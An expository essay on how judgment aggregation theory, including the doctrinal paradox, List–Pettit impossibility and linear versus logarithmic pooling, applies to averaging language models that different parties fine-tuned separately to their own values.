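# What values a merged model represents when parties tune it separately

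## Separate tuning, merging, and the problem of joint judgments

Model merging builds one AI model by doing arithmetic on the internal numbers of several others. Developers mostly use it to combine skills, but it can also combine values. Several groups who disagree about how a language model should behave can each adjust their own copy of the same model, and an engineer can then average the copies. Judgment aggregation, a field within law, philosophy and economics, studies how a group can form yes-or-no judgments on connected questions from its members' judgments. The field began with the observation that a group can contradict itself even when each member is consistent. Nobody has yet settled whether merged models can have the same problem, or what it would look like in them.

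Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) give a small example of the problem in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*. Suppose everyone accepts the rule that a model should give an output if and only if the output is both safe and helpful. Three evaluators then look at the same output.

| | Safe? | Helpful? | Give it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator 1 | yes | no | no |
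| Evaluator 2 | no | yes | no |
| Evaluator 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each of the three evaluators follows the rule, but their majority judgments are inconsistent with it. Two evaluators find the output safe, two find it helpful, and two would withhold it.

### Two procedures, two answers

This pattern was first noticed in law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* traces the formal theory to the "doctrinal paradox", and the paradox to Kornhauser and Sager's *Unpacking the Court* (1986). In the usual illustration, three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. The defendant is liable if and only if a contract forbade some act and the defendant did it. The table above describes this court if "safe" and "helpful" are replaced with "the contract forbade it" and "the defendant did it". Kornhauser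 and Sager argued that a court will be consistent if each judge decides consistently from case to case, but that the coherence of its law depends both on each judge's coherence and on whether the judges understand the criteria for coherence in compatible ways.

The *agenda* is the set of propositions that the group has to judge. In the example, these are "the output is safe", "the output is helpful" and "the model should give the output". A *premise* is a judgment that serves as a reason for another, as the judgments about safety and helpfulness do here. The *conclusion* is the judgment that the premises settle, which here is whether to give the output.

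Under the *premise-based procedure*, the group votes on each premise and then derives the conclusion. The evaluators vote two to one that the output is safe and two to one that it is helpful, so the model should give it. Under the *conclusion-based procedure*, each evaluator reaches a conclusion privately and the group counts only those conclusions. Two of the three conclude that the model should withhold the output, so it should. Neither group contradicts itself, but each procedure has a drawback. The premise-based group overrules two of its three members on whether to give the output, which is the only part of the decision the user sees. The conclusion-based group has no shared reason for its verdict, since most of its members think the output is safe and most think it is helpful.

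Conitzer and colleagues mention a common remedy of allowing only consistent sets of judgments and picking the one closest to what the members reported. They do not apply it to their own example. There, each evaluator's full set of answers differs from the three reports in four places in total, while "unsafe, unhelpful, withhold" differs in five. The remedy therefore rules out one option and leaves a three-way tie between the evaluators, which someone still has to break.

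### Tuning a copy and merging the copies

Suppose each evaluator, instead of voting, becomes a party that tunes a private copy of the same language model until it behaves as the party would like. An engineer then merges the copies into one model, and a user asks it for the disputed output. Does the merged model give it, and if so, can anyone say that the parties collectively judged it safe?

A language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called *parameters*, and a fixed procedure that uses them to calculate, for any given text, the probability of each possible next fragment. Training sets the parameters. *Fine-tuning* is a further, much smaller round of training that adjusts the parameters of a working model, the *base model*, for a narrower purpose.

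To instil values, developers usually tune a model on people's preferences. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. A person sees a prompt with two responses and picks the better one. Developers use many such picks to train a reward model, a scoring function r that gives the chance of a person preferring response y to response z as σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) converts any number to one between 0 and 1. Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of two points means about 88%. Further training then makes high-scoring responses more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. A popular shortcut, direct preference optimization, skips the reward model and adjusts the parameters directly from the comparisons.

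Either way, a party supplies choices between whole responses. In the example, evaluators 1 and 2 would both teach their copies to withhold the output, but for opposite reasons, and their choices need not record those reasons. The reasons may still leave a trace, because evaluator 1 will reward other safe responses and evaluator 2 other helpful ones. The strength of that trace is an empirical question.

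If the parties pooled their comparisons and trained a single model, the training run would aggregate them. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) likens the training objective to a hidden ballot box. Halpern and colleagues identify the voting rule in an idealised case as the Borda count, since the learned scores rank responses by how often people prefer each one to a randomly drawn rival. When the parties tune separately, each party's comparisons affect only its own copy, so any aggregation across parties has to happen in the merge.

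The merge itself is simple. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, defined a *task vector* as the tuned parameters minus the base parameters, number by number. Write θ₀ for the base model's parameters and θᵢ for those of party i's copy. The party's task vector is then τᵢ = θᵢ − θ₀, and for three parties the merged model is

θ_merged = θ₀ + λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂ + λ₃τ₃

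where the *mixing weight* λᵢ sets how much party i's changes count. If the mixing weights add up to one, the base parameters cancel and the formula reduces to λ₁θ₁ + λ₂θ₂ + λ₃θ₃, a plain weighted average of the three copies.

Ilharco and colleagues found that task vectors can be added and subtracted rather like ordinary quantities, which was not obvious in advance. They tuned a copy of GPT-2 Large, an early language model, on toxic comments and then subtracted the resulting task vector from the base model. The share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, with little loss of fluency. They also added task vectors from image classifiers. When they added them in pairs, the merged model kept on average 98.9% of the accuracy of the two separately tuned models. When they added all eight, the best merged model kept 91.2%.

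Averaging separately tuned models works mainly because they share a starting point. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, explain that one can shuffle the units inside a network, along with their connections, without changing what the network computes. Two networks trained from scratch will therefore have their units in unrelated orders, so averaging them mixes unrelated features. Copies of one base model keep the same order, and light tuning leaves them close together. Song and Zheng also show that the error of the midpoint between two models exceeds the average of their two errors by at most (L/8)‖θ₁ − θ₂‖², where L limits how sharply the error curves. This gives little assurance to parties who disagree. If error is measured by evaluator 1's standards, the bound guarantees only that the midpoint's error will not be much higher than the average of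 the errors of evaluator 1's own copy and an opponent's. It also doesn't show which of the disputed judgments will survive the merge.

### Why parties would merge

Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, proposed tuning one copy of a model per objective and averaging the copies, with conflicting human interests in mind. Their main argument is efficiency. A developer who wants to offer many balances between two objectives would ordinarily have to train a model for each balance, while merging needs two training runs and some arithmetic that takes little compute. In one test, they tuned one copy of the language model LLaMA-7b to write complete news summaries and another to write factual ones. Varying each copy's share of the average produced a range of compromises close to what they got by retraining for each balance.

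The same test shows another advantage, which is that the parties do not have to agree on mixing weights before training and can change them later without retraining. Tuning separately also helps with privacy, because each party can tune on its own premises and hand over parameters instead of data. Rame and colleagues therefore suggest the method for federated learning, in which many owners of private data jointly train a model. Hospitals or governments might agree to pool task vectors even if they would never pool their records of contested cases.

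Kim and Lee (2026), in *MAPES*, give a more recent indication of how much conflict a merge has to handle. They tuned four experts separately from one base model, for instruction-following, honesty, helpfulness and truthfulness, and merged them. Before tuning, they measured the direction in which each value would push the base model's parameters. The directions were moderately aligned, with an average cosine similarity of 0.51 (1 means identical and 0 unrelated). But for about 71% of the individual parameters they checked, the values conflicted on whether to increase or decrease the parameter. If that count includes every parameter on which even one value differs from the rest, the four values agree more often than chance, since four coin flips don't all match 87.5% of the time.

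Kim and Lee also report that a merged model's behaviour can be inconsistent with that of every expert that went into it. By this they mean that the merged model's probabilities resemble no expert's, not that the model contradicts itself. They treat the inconsistency as a defect and train the model further after the merge. In their controls, ordinary preference tuning at that stage accounts for most of the recovery. But a model that behaves like none of the parties might be either muddled or a decent compromise, and a benchmark average doesn't show which.

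### What a merge might combine

Merging averages numbers rather than counting votes as a committee does, but this does not avoid the paradox in general. Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, imagine three experts who each estimate a country's output per worker, its number of workers and its GDP, which is the product of the other two. Each expert's figures are consistent, but the averages are not. The average estimates of €103,000 per worker and 30 million workers imply a GDP of €3,090 billion, while the experts' GDP estimates average about €3,016 billion. Taking medians also fails, and the field's impossibility theorems show that the problem extends far beyond these rules.

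With averages, as with votes, the answer depends on *what* the group averages. For tuned models there are at least three candidates. The group could average the *outputs* by running every copy on each request and combining the answers. *USA* (2026), a paper on training language agents, objects that this multiplies the computation required and that generated texts have no meaningful average. The first objection is right, but the second goes too far, since one can average the probabilities that the copies assign to the next fragment of text or to a fixed set of candidate responses. The group could also average the *internal judgments*, meaning whatever states inside each copy track whether a response is safe or helpful, if such states exist. Finally, it could average the *parameters*. The merging formula operates only on these, so any change it makes to internal judgments or outputs is a side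 effect.

A toy case, not taken from any published paper, shows how much that side effect matters. A model has two adjustable parameters, a safety score and a helpfulness score, both zero in the base model, and a fixed rule that gives the output only when both scores are above zero. Evaluator 1 tunes a copy to (+1, −1), evaluator 2 to (−1, +1) and evaluator 3 to (+1, +1). Merging the copies with weights of one third each makes both scores +1/3, so the merged model gives the output. If the model instead has a single parameter, a score for giving the output, the evaluators tune it to −1, −1 and +1. The merged score is then −1/3, so the merged model withholds the output.

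Before the merge, a tester who checked only whether each copy gave the output could not tell the two designs apart, because the parties and the behaviour of their copies are the same in both. After the merge, one design gives the premise-based answer and the other gives the conclusion-based one. Real networks have billions of parameters, none of them labelled "safety", and the central question is which of the two toy designs they resemble more closely, if either.

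Very little published work addresses the problem of joint judgments in merged models. Conitzer and colleagues bring judgment aggregation to AI training, but for pooled feedback rather than merged copies. The survey by Halpern and colleagues, from June 2026, has sections on the Borda count, near-duplicate responses, sparse feedback and several other topics, but none on merging or judgment aggregation. Dietrich and List remark in passing that the problem arises when someone combines the inputs of several AI agents. The closest work is probably *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks* (2026), which applies aggregation theory to three language models, each aligned to a different attribute, but combines their beliefs about candidate responses rather than their parameters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry with "belief merging" in its title uses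 the term for combining logical formulas into a consistent whole. *Prompts to Proxies* (2025) lists tuning a model for each community and then merging the results among the ways to make AI reflect diverse values. No published paper appears to apply judgment aggregation to merged parameters, so any claim that links the two has to be derived and is only as reliable as its assumptions.

Related work suggests four views of what merging does. The first is that merging averages the parties' conclusions, because each task vector carries preferences about outputs and the merge adds them up. At equal strength, two parties who want to withhold the output would then outweigh one who does not. The second is that merging averages the judgments behind the conclusions, because all the copies inherit the base model's way of representing things like safety and helpfulness. On this view, the merged model would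 give the output. The third is that merging is a vote on each parameter. Some methods literally use a vote to choose a plus or minus sign for each one, but such a vote need not match any procedure for deciding propositions. The fourth is that the parties must aggregate their values explicitly before any tuning, using a rule they have chosen and can inspect.

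## What judgment aggregation proves impossible and possible

All four views liken merging to some way of combining judgments, and every such method has proven limits. *Aggregating sets of judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) proves that no rule in a very wide class can solve the problem the three evaluators had with majority voting.

### The first impossibility theorem

The theorem concerns a group of two or more members and an agenda that includes "p", "q", "p and q" and their negations. In the evaluators' case, p is "the output is safe" and q is "the output is helpful". Since everyone accepts the rule, "p and q" comes to the same thing as "the model should give the output". An aggregation rule takes every member's judgments on the whole agenda and returns one set of judgments for the group. List and Pettit wanted such a rule to meet four conditions:

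- *Universal domain.* The rule works for every combination of judgments that the members might hold, provided that each member is consistent and judges every proposition.
- *Collective rationality.* The group is as rational as its members. It accepts either each proposition or its negation, never both, and it accepts whatever follows from the propositions it accepts.
- *Anonymity.* It doesn't matter who holds which judgments. If two members swap all their judgments, the group's judgments stay the same.
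- *Systematicity.* The group's judgment on a proposition depends only on which members accept that proposition, and it depends on them in the same way for every proposition.

No aggregation rule meets all four conditions. Systematicity and anonymity together imply that only the number of supporters counts, so if two propositions have equally many supporters, the group must accept both or reject both. Two of the three evaluators support "safe", two support "helpful" and two support "withhold", so the group must accept all three propositions or reject all three. If it accepts them, it withholds an output it judges safe and helpful. If it rejects them, it gives an output it judges unsafe and unhelpful. Either result breaks the rule that an output should be given if, and only if, it is safe and helpful.

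The example extends to larger odd-numbered groups if members are added in pairs, one who accepts both premises and one who rejects both. Each pair adds one supporter to each of "safe", "helpful" and "withhold", so the three counts stay equal. An even-numbered group can split equally between "give" and "withhold", and then it has to accept both or neither.

The argument doesn't depend on majority voting, so it also applies to a two-thirds rule or a rule that sides with the minority. Dietrich and List (2005), in *Arrow's theorem in judgment aggregation*, showed that dropping anonymity, which allows unequal votes, leaves only dictatorships on this agenda, in which the group always adopts the judgments of one member. A weighted vote on each proposition therefore fails too, unless one party outweighs all the others combined. This matters for merging because mixing weights look like a natural way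 to settle disputes between parties.

### When independence forces a dictator

Systematicity is a demanding condition, since a cautious group might reasonably require more support for giving an output than for withholding it. A weaker condition, *independence*, requires the group's judgment on a proposition to depend only on the members' judgments on that proposition, but allows the rule to differ between propositions. *Unanimity* requires the group to accept whatever every member accepts. Dietrich and List proved that on richly connected agendas, only dictatorships satisfy independence and unanimity together with universal domain and collective rationality. Dokow and Holzman (2010), in *Aggregation of binary evaluations*, independently proved the same result and showed exactly which agendas it holds for. Mongin (2018), in *Judgment Aggregation*, treats results of this type as the field's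 "canonical theorem".

The precise term for a "richly connected" agenda is *totally blocked*. The definition uses sets of judgments that are contradictory but become consistent when any one judgment is removed, such as "safe, helpful, withhold". Anyone who accepts all but one of the judgments in such a set must reject the last. Someone who accepts "helpful" must therefore go from "safe" to "give", and someone who accepts "withhold" must go from "safe" to "unhelpful". An agenda is totally blocked if chains of such steps lead from every possible judgment to every other, including from each judgment to its own opposite. Dokow and Holzman proved that an agenda forces a dictator if and only if it is totally blocked and its constraints are not purely about whether the number of "yes" answers is odd or even.

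The exception for odd and even is of little practical use. List and Puppe (2007), in *Judgment aggregation*, give the example of the agenda "p", "q" and "p if and only if q". An odd-numbered group can stay consistent on this agenda by accepting each proposition that an odd number of members accept. But if one more member comes to accept a proposition the group already accepts, the count becomes even and the group rejects it.

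In a ranking of three or more options, if A beats B and B beats C, then A must beat C, and chains of such inferences link all the comparisons on the agenda. Dietrich and List used these links to derive a version of Arrow's theorem, the best-known impossibility result about voting, from their own impossibility result. Preference tuning also relies on comparisons between responses, so a group that tried to settle each comparison separately would face the same problem even with only three candidate responses.

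The evaluators' own agenda is not richly connected. Dokow and Holzman found that no chain leads from a "no" on any of the three propositions back to a "yes". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry lists the equivalent court agenda among those that force a dictator, but this is a mistake. The group can avoid a dictator by accepting each of "safe", "helpful" and "give" only if every member accepts it, and rejecting it otherwise. The group's judgments are then always consistent. In the example, the group calls the output unsafe and unhelpful and withholds it.

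That rule gives every evaluator a veto, and the alternatives are no better. List and Puppe report that when the premises settle the conclusion, all rules that satisfy these conditions and never count extra support against a proposition are *oligarchic*, meaning that a fixed set of evaluators decides whenever they agree and a preset default applies whenever they don't.

Even this limited freedom disappears if the parties also disagree about how the premises bear on the decision, as parties with different values often will. This disagreement adds a fourth proposition to the agenda, "the safe-and-helpful rule gives the right answer for this output". Someone who thinks the output unsafe and the rule's answer wrong must conclude that the model should give the output. This inference supplies the missing step from a "no" to a "yes". Listing the minimal contradictions shows that the enlarged agenda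 is totally blocked and that its constraints are not purely parity (odd-or-even) constraints. By Dokow and Holzman's theorem, only dictatorships now satisfy both independence and unanimity.

A merged model also may not respect unanimity. Filmus (2025), in *Aggregation of evaluations without unanimity*, extended the theory to rules that need not respect it, and formalised the main results in the proof-checking language Lean. Filmus cites an earlier theorem by Elchanan Mossel that, for rankings of three options, dropping unanimity adds only two kinds of rule. One always reverses a single member's judgments, and the other fixes two of the pairwise comparisons in advance. Filmus also proved that checking groups of two is enough to determine whether an agenda permits only trivial rules of this sort.

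Independence is the most disputed condition. Critics object that it requires the group to ignore the connections between propositions, even though those connections create the whole difficulty. List and Puppe have reservations about it but defend it because it helps prevent members from gaining by misreporting their judgments. Most practical ways of avoiding the impossibility results drop independence for at least some propositions.

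### Escape routes and what they cost

Slavkovik (2016), in *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation*, interprets the impossibility results to mean that groups have too many imperfect rules to choose from, rather than none. The condition a group relaxes determines what it loses.

Before relaxing any of them, the parties could check whether they need the whole of their rule. Grandi (2018), in *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory*, proved that majority voting is always consistent exactly when one can write the constraint on judgments as a list of "either ... or" clauses with at most two items each. The evaluators' rule consists of three clauses:

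- withhold the output, or it is safe;
- withhold the output, or it is helpful;
- it is unsafe, or it is unhelpful, or give it.

Only the last has three items, so it alone causes the paradox. If the parties agreed that a model must never give an unsafe or unhelpful output, but left open whether it must give every other output, an odd number of them could vote by majority on all three questions without breaking their rule. But the group could then judge an output safe and helpful and still withhold it, without having a reason to give the user.

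**Deciding the premises.** In a premise-based procedure, the group votes on the premises and derives the conclusion from them. This gives up systematicity, because it treats premises and conclusions differently, and it can override even a unanimous view on the conclusion. List and Pettit imagine employee-owners deciding whether to forgo a pay rise to buy a safety device. Each would agree only if the danger is serious, the device is effective and the lost pay is bearable. If there are three employees and each doubts a different condition, every premise has a two-thirds majority, so the procedure commits the group to a sacrifice that all three oppose.

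The parties also have to agree on which propositions are the premises. List and Puppe point out that if the court's legal rule is itself on the agenda, any three of the four propositions can serve as premises, and each choice leads to a different set of collective judgments. But they also cite work by Bovens and Rabinowicz and by List which found that, under a broad range of assumptions, deciding by premises is more reliable than voting on the conclusion. That argument assumes there are correct answers, so it is much stronger when the parties disagree about whether an output contains a factual error than when they disagree about how much offence is acceptable.

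**Requiring large majorities.** If each member is consistent, a group can avoid contradicting itself by accepting only propositions that a large enough majority accepts. In the evaluators' agenda, every minimal contradiction (one that disappears if any proposition is removed) has at most three propositions, so requiring more than two-thirds support is enough. If the group accepted all three, fewer than a third of the members would reject each one, so at least one member would accept them all, which a consistent member cannot do. List and Pettit gave a general threshold of (k − 1)/k, where k is the number of propositions on the agenda, counting each with its negation as one. List and Puppe report that k can instead be the size of the largest minimal contradiction. If that size is three on an agenda of a hundred propositions, the required support falls from more than 99% to just over two-thirds.

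A supermajority rule can leave the group's judgments incomplete. In the example, "safe", "helpful" and "withhold" each have exactly two-thirds support, which is not enough, so the group has no view on any of them. List and Pettit warn that a group which acts only on broad agreement may end up "in a state of suspended animation". A group may also fail to accept what follows from its own judgments. If seven parties in ten find an output safe, seven find it helpful and four find it both, the group accepts that the output is safe and that it is helpful but has no view on whether to give it. Requiring unanimity solves this second problem but lets every party block a judgment. List and Puppe report that on richly connected agendas, even if a group may have no view on some propositions, only oligarchies meet the independence and unanimity conditions while ensuring that the group's judgments are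 consistent and that it accepts what follows from them. A language model can't leave a case undecided, because refusing is itself a response, so whoever chooses its default behaviour decides every case on which the group has no view.

List (2002), in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*, gave up universal domain and considered only cases where the members can be lined up so that, for every proposition, all those who accept it stand on one side of all those who reject it. With an odd number of members, majority voting then always returns the middle member's judgments, which are consistent. The evaluators cannot be lined up this way. Evaluator 2 alone rejects "safe", evaluator 1 alone rejects "helpful" and evaluator 3 alone accepts "give", so each would have to stand at an end, but a line has only two ends. Parties who differ only in how strict they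 are might well line up, but parties who disagree about what to be strict about probably won't.

**Choosing the nearest consistent set.** The remedy that Conitzer and colleagues mention is one of several *distance-based* rules. These usually measure closeness by Hamming distance, the number of propositions on which two sets differ. They guarantee consistency but give up independence, since a change of mind about one proposition can alter the group's judgment on another. The group also has to choose how to combine the members' distances. *An Introduction to Belief Merging and its Links with Judgment Aggregation* (Everaere, Konieczny and Marquis, 2017) gives an example with three agents and five permitted results. One result matches two agents perfectly but differs from the third agent's view on three propositions. Two other results differ from each agent's view on at most two. All three results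 tie on total distance. A rule that first minimises the largest distance selects the two compromises, while a rule that gives priority to perfect matches selects the first result. Neither choice is more logical, so this is a further question of values on which the parties could disagree.

List and Pettit also discuss letting one person decide only when a paradox arises. In a merge, that person would probably be the engineer who sets the mixing weights, whether or not the parties agreed to this.

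### Replacing judgments with probabilities

All these results concern yes-or-no judgments. A language model works with probabilities, which are easier to combine. A *linear pool* is a weighted arithmetic average of the members' probabilities. If the three evaluators are certain of their judgments, their probabilities are 1, 0 and 1 for "safe", 0, 1 and 1 for "helpful", and 0, 0 and 1 for "both". With equal weights, the pooled probabilities are 2/3 for "safe", 2/3 for "helpful" and 1/3 for "both".

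These numbers are coherent. They fit a case where an output is equally likely to be safe but unhelpful, helpful but unsafe, or both safe and helpful. The probability of "both" can be no higher than that of either premise, and no lower than the sum of the premises' probabilities minus one. Here the pooled probability of "both" is exactly at the lower limit, 2/3 + 2/3 − 1 = 1/3. If each party's probabilities satisfy these limits, their average does too, because the limits involve only sums. Averaging broke the constraint on the experts' GDP estimates because that constraint involved a product.

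Linear pools are also the only pooling rules that satisfy independence when judgments are probabilities. Kevin McConway and Carl Wagner each proved a version of this result in the early 1980s. Suppose that the pooled probability of an event depends only on the parties' probabilities for that event, and is zero if they all give it zero. Suppose also that events A and B cannot both happen, and that possibly neither does. The pooled probability of "A or B" must be the sum of the pooled probabilities of A and B. If every party gives B zero, "A or B" must get the same pooled probability as A, so the same function F applies to both events. Repeating this step extends F to every event. Therefore F(x + y) = F(x) + F(y), where x and y list the parties' probabilities for A and B. The only such functions that stay between 0 and 1 are weighted averages. Independence and unanimity thus allow any set of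 weights when judgments are probabilities, although they allow only dictators when judgments are yes-or-no and the agenda is rich.

A drawback of the linear pool is that it can fail to preserve independence in a different sense, that of probability theory. Two propositions are independent in this sense if the probability of both is the product of their separate probabilities. This holds for each evaluator, since 1 × 0 = 0, 0 × 1 = 0 and 1 × 1 = 1. It doesn't hold for the pool, because 2/3 × 2/3 is 4/9 and not 1/3. Someone who adopted the pooled opinion and then learned that the output was safe would lower the probability that it was helpful from 2/3 to 1/2, so the pooled opinion contains a conflict between safety and helpfulness that no evaluator believes in.

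Pooling also postpones the decision, since the model must eventually either give the output or withhold it. If the group accepts whatever is more likely than not, it accepts "safe" and "helpful", each at 2/3, and rejects "give" at 1/3, which recreates the paradox.

A *logarithmic pool* multiplies the probabilities instead of adding them. For each possible outcome x, the pooled probability is proportional to

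p₁(x)^w₁ × p₂(x)^w₂ × p₃(x)^w₃

where the weights wᵢ add up to one, and one then rescales the results so that they sum to one. A party with a positive weight that gives an outcome zero probability therefore vetoes it. If the evaluators are certain, they veto every combination between them and the pool is undefined. Suppose instead that each is 95% confident of every judgment about safety and helpfulness, and treats the two as independent. With equal weights, the two pools compare as follows.

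| | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 65% | 73% |
| Helpful | 65% | 73% |
| Both, if the group pools all four combinations of safe and helpful | 33% | 53% |
| Both, if the group pools only "both" against "not both" | 33% | 22% |
| Helpful, if the group pools and then learns that the output is safe | 51% | 73% |
| Helpful, if each evaluator learns that the output is safe and the group then pools | 65% | 73% |

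The logarithmic pool keeps safety and helpfulness independent, since 73% of 73% is 53%. It also gives the same result whether the parties learn a fact before or after pooling, a property called *external Bayesianity*. Learning a fact multiplies each party's probability for an outcome by the same factor, and because the weights add up to one, the pooled probability is multiplied by that factor once. In 1984 Christian Genest proved that, under mild conditions, only logarithmic pools have this property and also calculate each outcome's pooled probability, before rescaling, from the parties' probabilities for that outcome alone. The linear pool lacks the property unless one party has all the weight, so the parties cannot have the advantages of both pools.

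The logarithmic pool's result, however, depends on how finely the outcomes are divided. When the evaluators pool all four combinations, the probability of "both" is 53%, and a group that acts on whatever is more likely than not gives the output. When they pool only their conclusions, the probability is 22% and the group withholds it. The choice between premises and conclusion therefore still matters when judgments are expressed as probabilities. The linear pool gives 33% either way. List and Puppe mention a more general limit, due to Klaus Nehring. Even when beliefs come in degrees, no anonymous rule can both treat the premises independently and always respect the members' unanimous preferences about the outcome.

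A language model turns its logits into probabilities by exponentiating and rescaling them, so averaging several models' logits for the same set of options gives exactly the logarithmic pool of their probabilities. Averaging the models' parameters may not give the same result, because logits are generally not a linear function of parameters.

### Why merged parameters can't be inconsistent

The argument from the theorems to merging is a derivation, not a published result. A model can run on any list of numbers of the right length, so any such list is a valid set of parameters. A weighted average of valid sets is therefore also valid, and collective rationality holds trivially for parameters. The other conditions hold as well. A merge accepts any set of tuned copies, and equal mixing weights make it anonymous. Each merged parameter depends only on the parties' settings for that parameter, and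 the same formula applies to every parameter. If the weights add up to one, the merge keeps every parameter value on which the parties agree.

A plain average therefore satisfies the numerical counterpart of every condition in the impossibility theorems, without a dictator. This doesn't contradict the theorems, because they apply only when judgments on some propositions rule out judgments on others, and no parameter's value rules out a value of another.

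We get judgments from the model only by inferring them from its behaviour, for instance by asking whether an output is safe and whether it is helpful, then checking whether the model will produce it. These answers constrain one another, so any inconsistency must appear among them. An inconsistency must also involve more than one question, because a model's probabilities for the possible answers to a single question always add up to one.

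This could happen in a third toy design, where the model has three separate parameters, one score each for "safe", "helpful" and "give", and answers yes to a question if its score is above zero. The evaluators tune their copies to (+1, −1, −1), (−1, +1, −1) and (+1, +1, +1), and every copy follows the rule. The average is (+1/3, +1/3, −1/3), so the merged model breaks the rule by calling the output safe and helpful but withholding it. Nothing is wrong with its parameters, and a tester who asked only one of the three questions would find nothing wrong with the answer.

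## The view that merging averages conclusions and so adds up preferences

Merged parameters can't contradict one another, so any collective values have to show up in what the merged model does. On the first of the four views, merging adds up the parties' preferences about outputs. The argument for this view has three steps. Each step rests on published work, but the whole argument is a derivation and is no more certain than its least certain step.

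### From averaged parameters to added rewards

The first step concerns small changes. For any given text, a model's parameters determine its logits, one raw score for each possible next fragment. If tuning moves the parameters only slightly, each logit changes almost in proportion to the move:

logits(θ₀ + τᵢ) ≈ logits(θ₀) + G·τᵢ

Here G lists how fast each logit changes with each parameter at the base model. All parties start from the same base model, so they share G. The merged model's logits are then roughly logits(θ₀) + G·(λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂ + λ₃τ₃). If the mixing weights add up to one, this is the weighted average of the parties' logits.

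The second step is the identity already given: averaging logits yields the logarithmic pool of the parties' probabilities.

The third step brings in preferences. Call a model's probability distribution over responses its *policy*. Preference tuning seeks the highest expected reward minus the penalty for leaving the base model, which is usually a number β times the KL divergence, a common measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. This problem has a known exact solution, which Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026), in *PoEM*, use as their starting point. If party i has reward rᵢ, its ideal policy gives each response y a probability proportional to

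π₀(y) · exp(rᵢ(y)/β)

where π₀ is the base model's policy. In a logarithmic pool of three such policies, the base factors combine into a single π₀, and the exponents add up:

π₀(y) · exp((λ₁r₁(y) + λ₂r₂(y) + λ₃r₃(y))/β)

Tuning on the weighted sum of the parties' rewards would produce this same policy. So if all three steps hold, averaging the parameters gives the model that the parties would have trained together on that sum.

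Suppose a base model is equally likely to output A or B. Party 1's copy has log-odds of +2 for A, meaning that A's logit is two points higher than B's, so it gives A 88% of the time. Party 2's copy has log-odds of −1 and gives A 27% of the time. With equal mixing weights, the average log-odds are +0.5, so the logarithmic pool gives A 62% of the time. The linear pool, which averages 88% and 27%, gives A 57% of the time. The logarithmic pool favours party 1 more because log-odds have no upper or lower limit, whereas probabilities flatten out near 0 and 1, so averaging probabilities gives less weight to strong preferences.

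The same arithmetic applies to the toy model, in which the three evaluators tuned a single score for giving the disputed output to −1, −1 and +1. If the scores are log-odds, the merged score of −1/3 means that the model gives the output 42% of the time, so it withholds the output more often than not, in line with the majority. But if evaluator 3 feels three times as strongly and tunes the score to +3, the average becomes +1/3 and the model gives the output more often than not. On this view, merging therefore differs from the strict conclusion-based procedure, which counts votes, because it adds up the strengths of the parties' preferences. Both procedures leave out the parties' reasons.

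The logarithmic pool can also be justified without referring to the parties' rewards. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) considers a developer who penalises a model for moving away from several reference models at once, and proves that the best policy is a weighted geometric average of the references, adjusted for the reward. If the references are the parties' copies and there is no further reward, the best policy is the copies' logarithmic pool, which therefore has the smallest weighted total KL divergence from itself to the copies. But KL divergence isn't symmetric, and the linear pool has the smallest weighted total when the divergence is measured from the copies to the compromise. The first measure heavily penalises a compromise that produces responses a party would almost never give, while the second heavily penalises one that rarely produces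 responses a party would often give. Parties that mainly want to rule out certain responses therefore have reason to prefer the logarithmic pool.

The fact that real training never reaches the exact optimum is not enough to defeat the third step. Hamidieh and colleagues point out that every tuned copy is exactly optimal for *some* reward, β·log(πᵢ/π₀), which they call its implicit reward. A logarithmic pool is therefore always optimal for a weighted sum of implicit rewards, no matter how badly the tuning went. But this also means that the third step shows rather little about what the parties intended. If a party's training accidentally taught its copy to prefer long answers, the pool adds up that preference along with the intended ones.

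### The origin of the view in rewarded soups

Rame and colleagues based their method on two working hypotheses. The first is that the merged model scores at least as high on each reward as the weighted average of the separate copies' scores. The second is that changing the mixing weights produces the full range of best available compromises, where no model can do better on one reward without doing worse on another. If the second hypothesis is true, then for every weighted sum of rewards, some set of mixing weights gives the best model for that sum.

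They proved that both hypotheses roughly hold in a simplified case, where each party's score falls with the square of the distance from its ideal parameters. In the simplest version, party i's score at parameters θ is its best score minus ηᵢ‖θ − θᵢ‖², where ηᵢ sets how steeply the score falls. Let μᵢ be the weight that party i's reward is supposed to have. Setting the slope of the weighted sum of scores to zero shows that the best model is a weighted average of the copies, with party i's mixing weight proportional to μᵢηᵢ. For the same μᵢ, a party whose score falls more steeply should therefore have a larger mixing weight.

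If the steepness also varies between parameters, one mixing weight per party may not be enough. For two parties, Rame and colleagues bound how far the merged model can fall short of the best possible one, using M, the largest ratio between the two parties' steepness on any one parameter. Suppose each party scores 1 on its own copy and 0 on the other's, and both rewards count equally. The merged model then averages 0.75, which is optimal if M is 1. The best possible model averages at most 0.78 if M is 2 and 0.92 if M is 10.

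*Merge and Guide* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of such a shortfall in a model with two parameters. Party 1's ideal is (1, 1) and party 2's is (3, −1), and party 2's score falls four times as steeply along the second parameter. Equal averaging gives (2, 0), but the sum of the two rewards is highest at (2, −0.6). The average score is −3.5 at the first point and −2.6 at the second. Party 1 does better under equal averaging, at party 2's expense. Extending the example shows that the best single mixing weight for party 2 is 5/7, which raises the average score to about −2.86 and recovers most of the loss.

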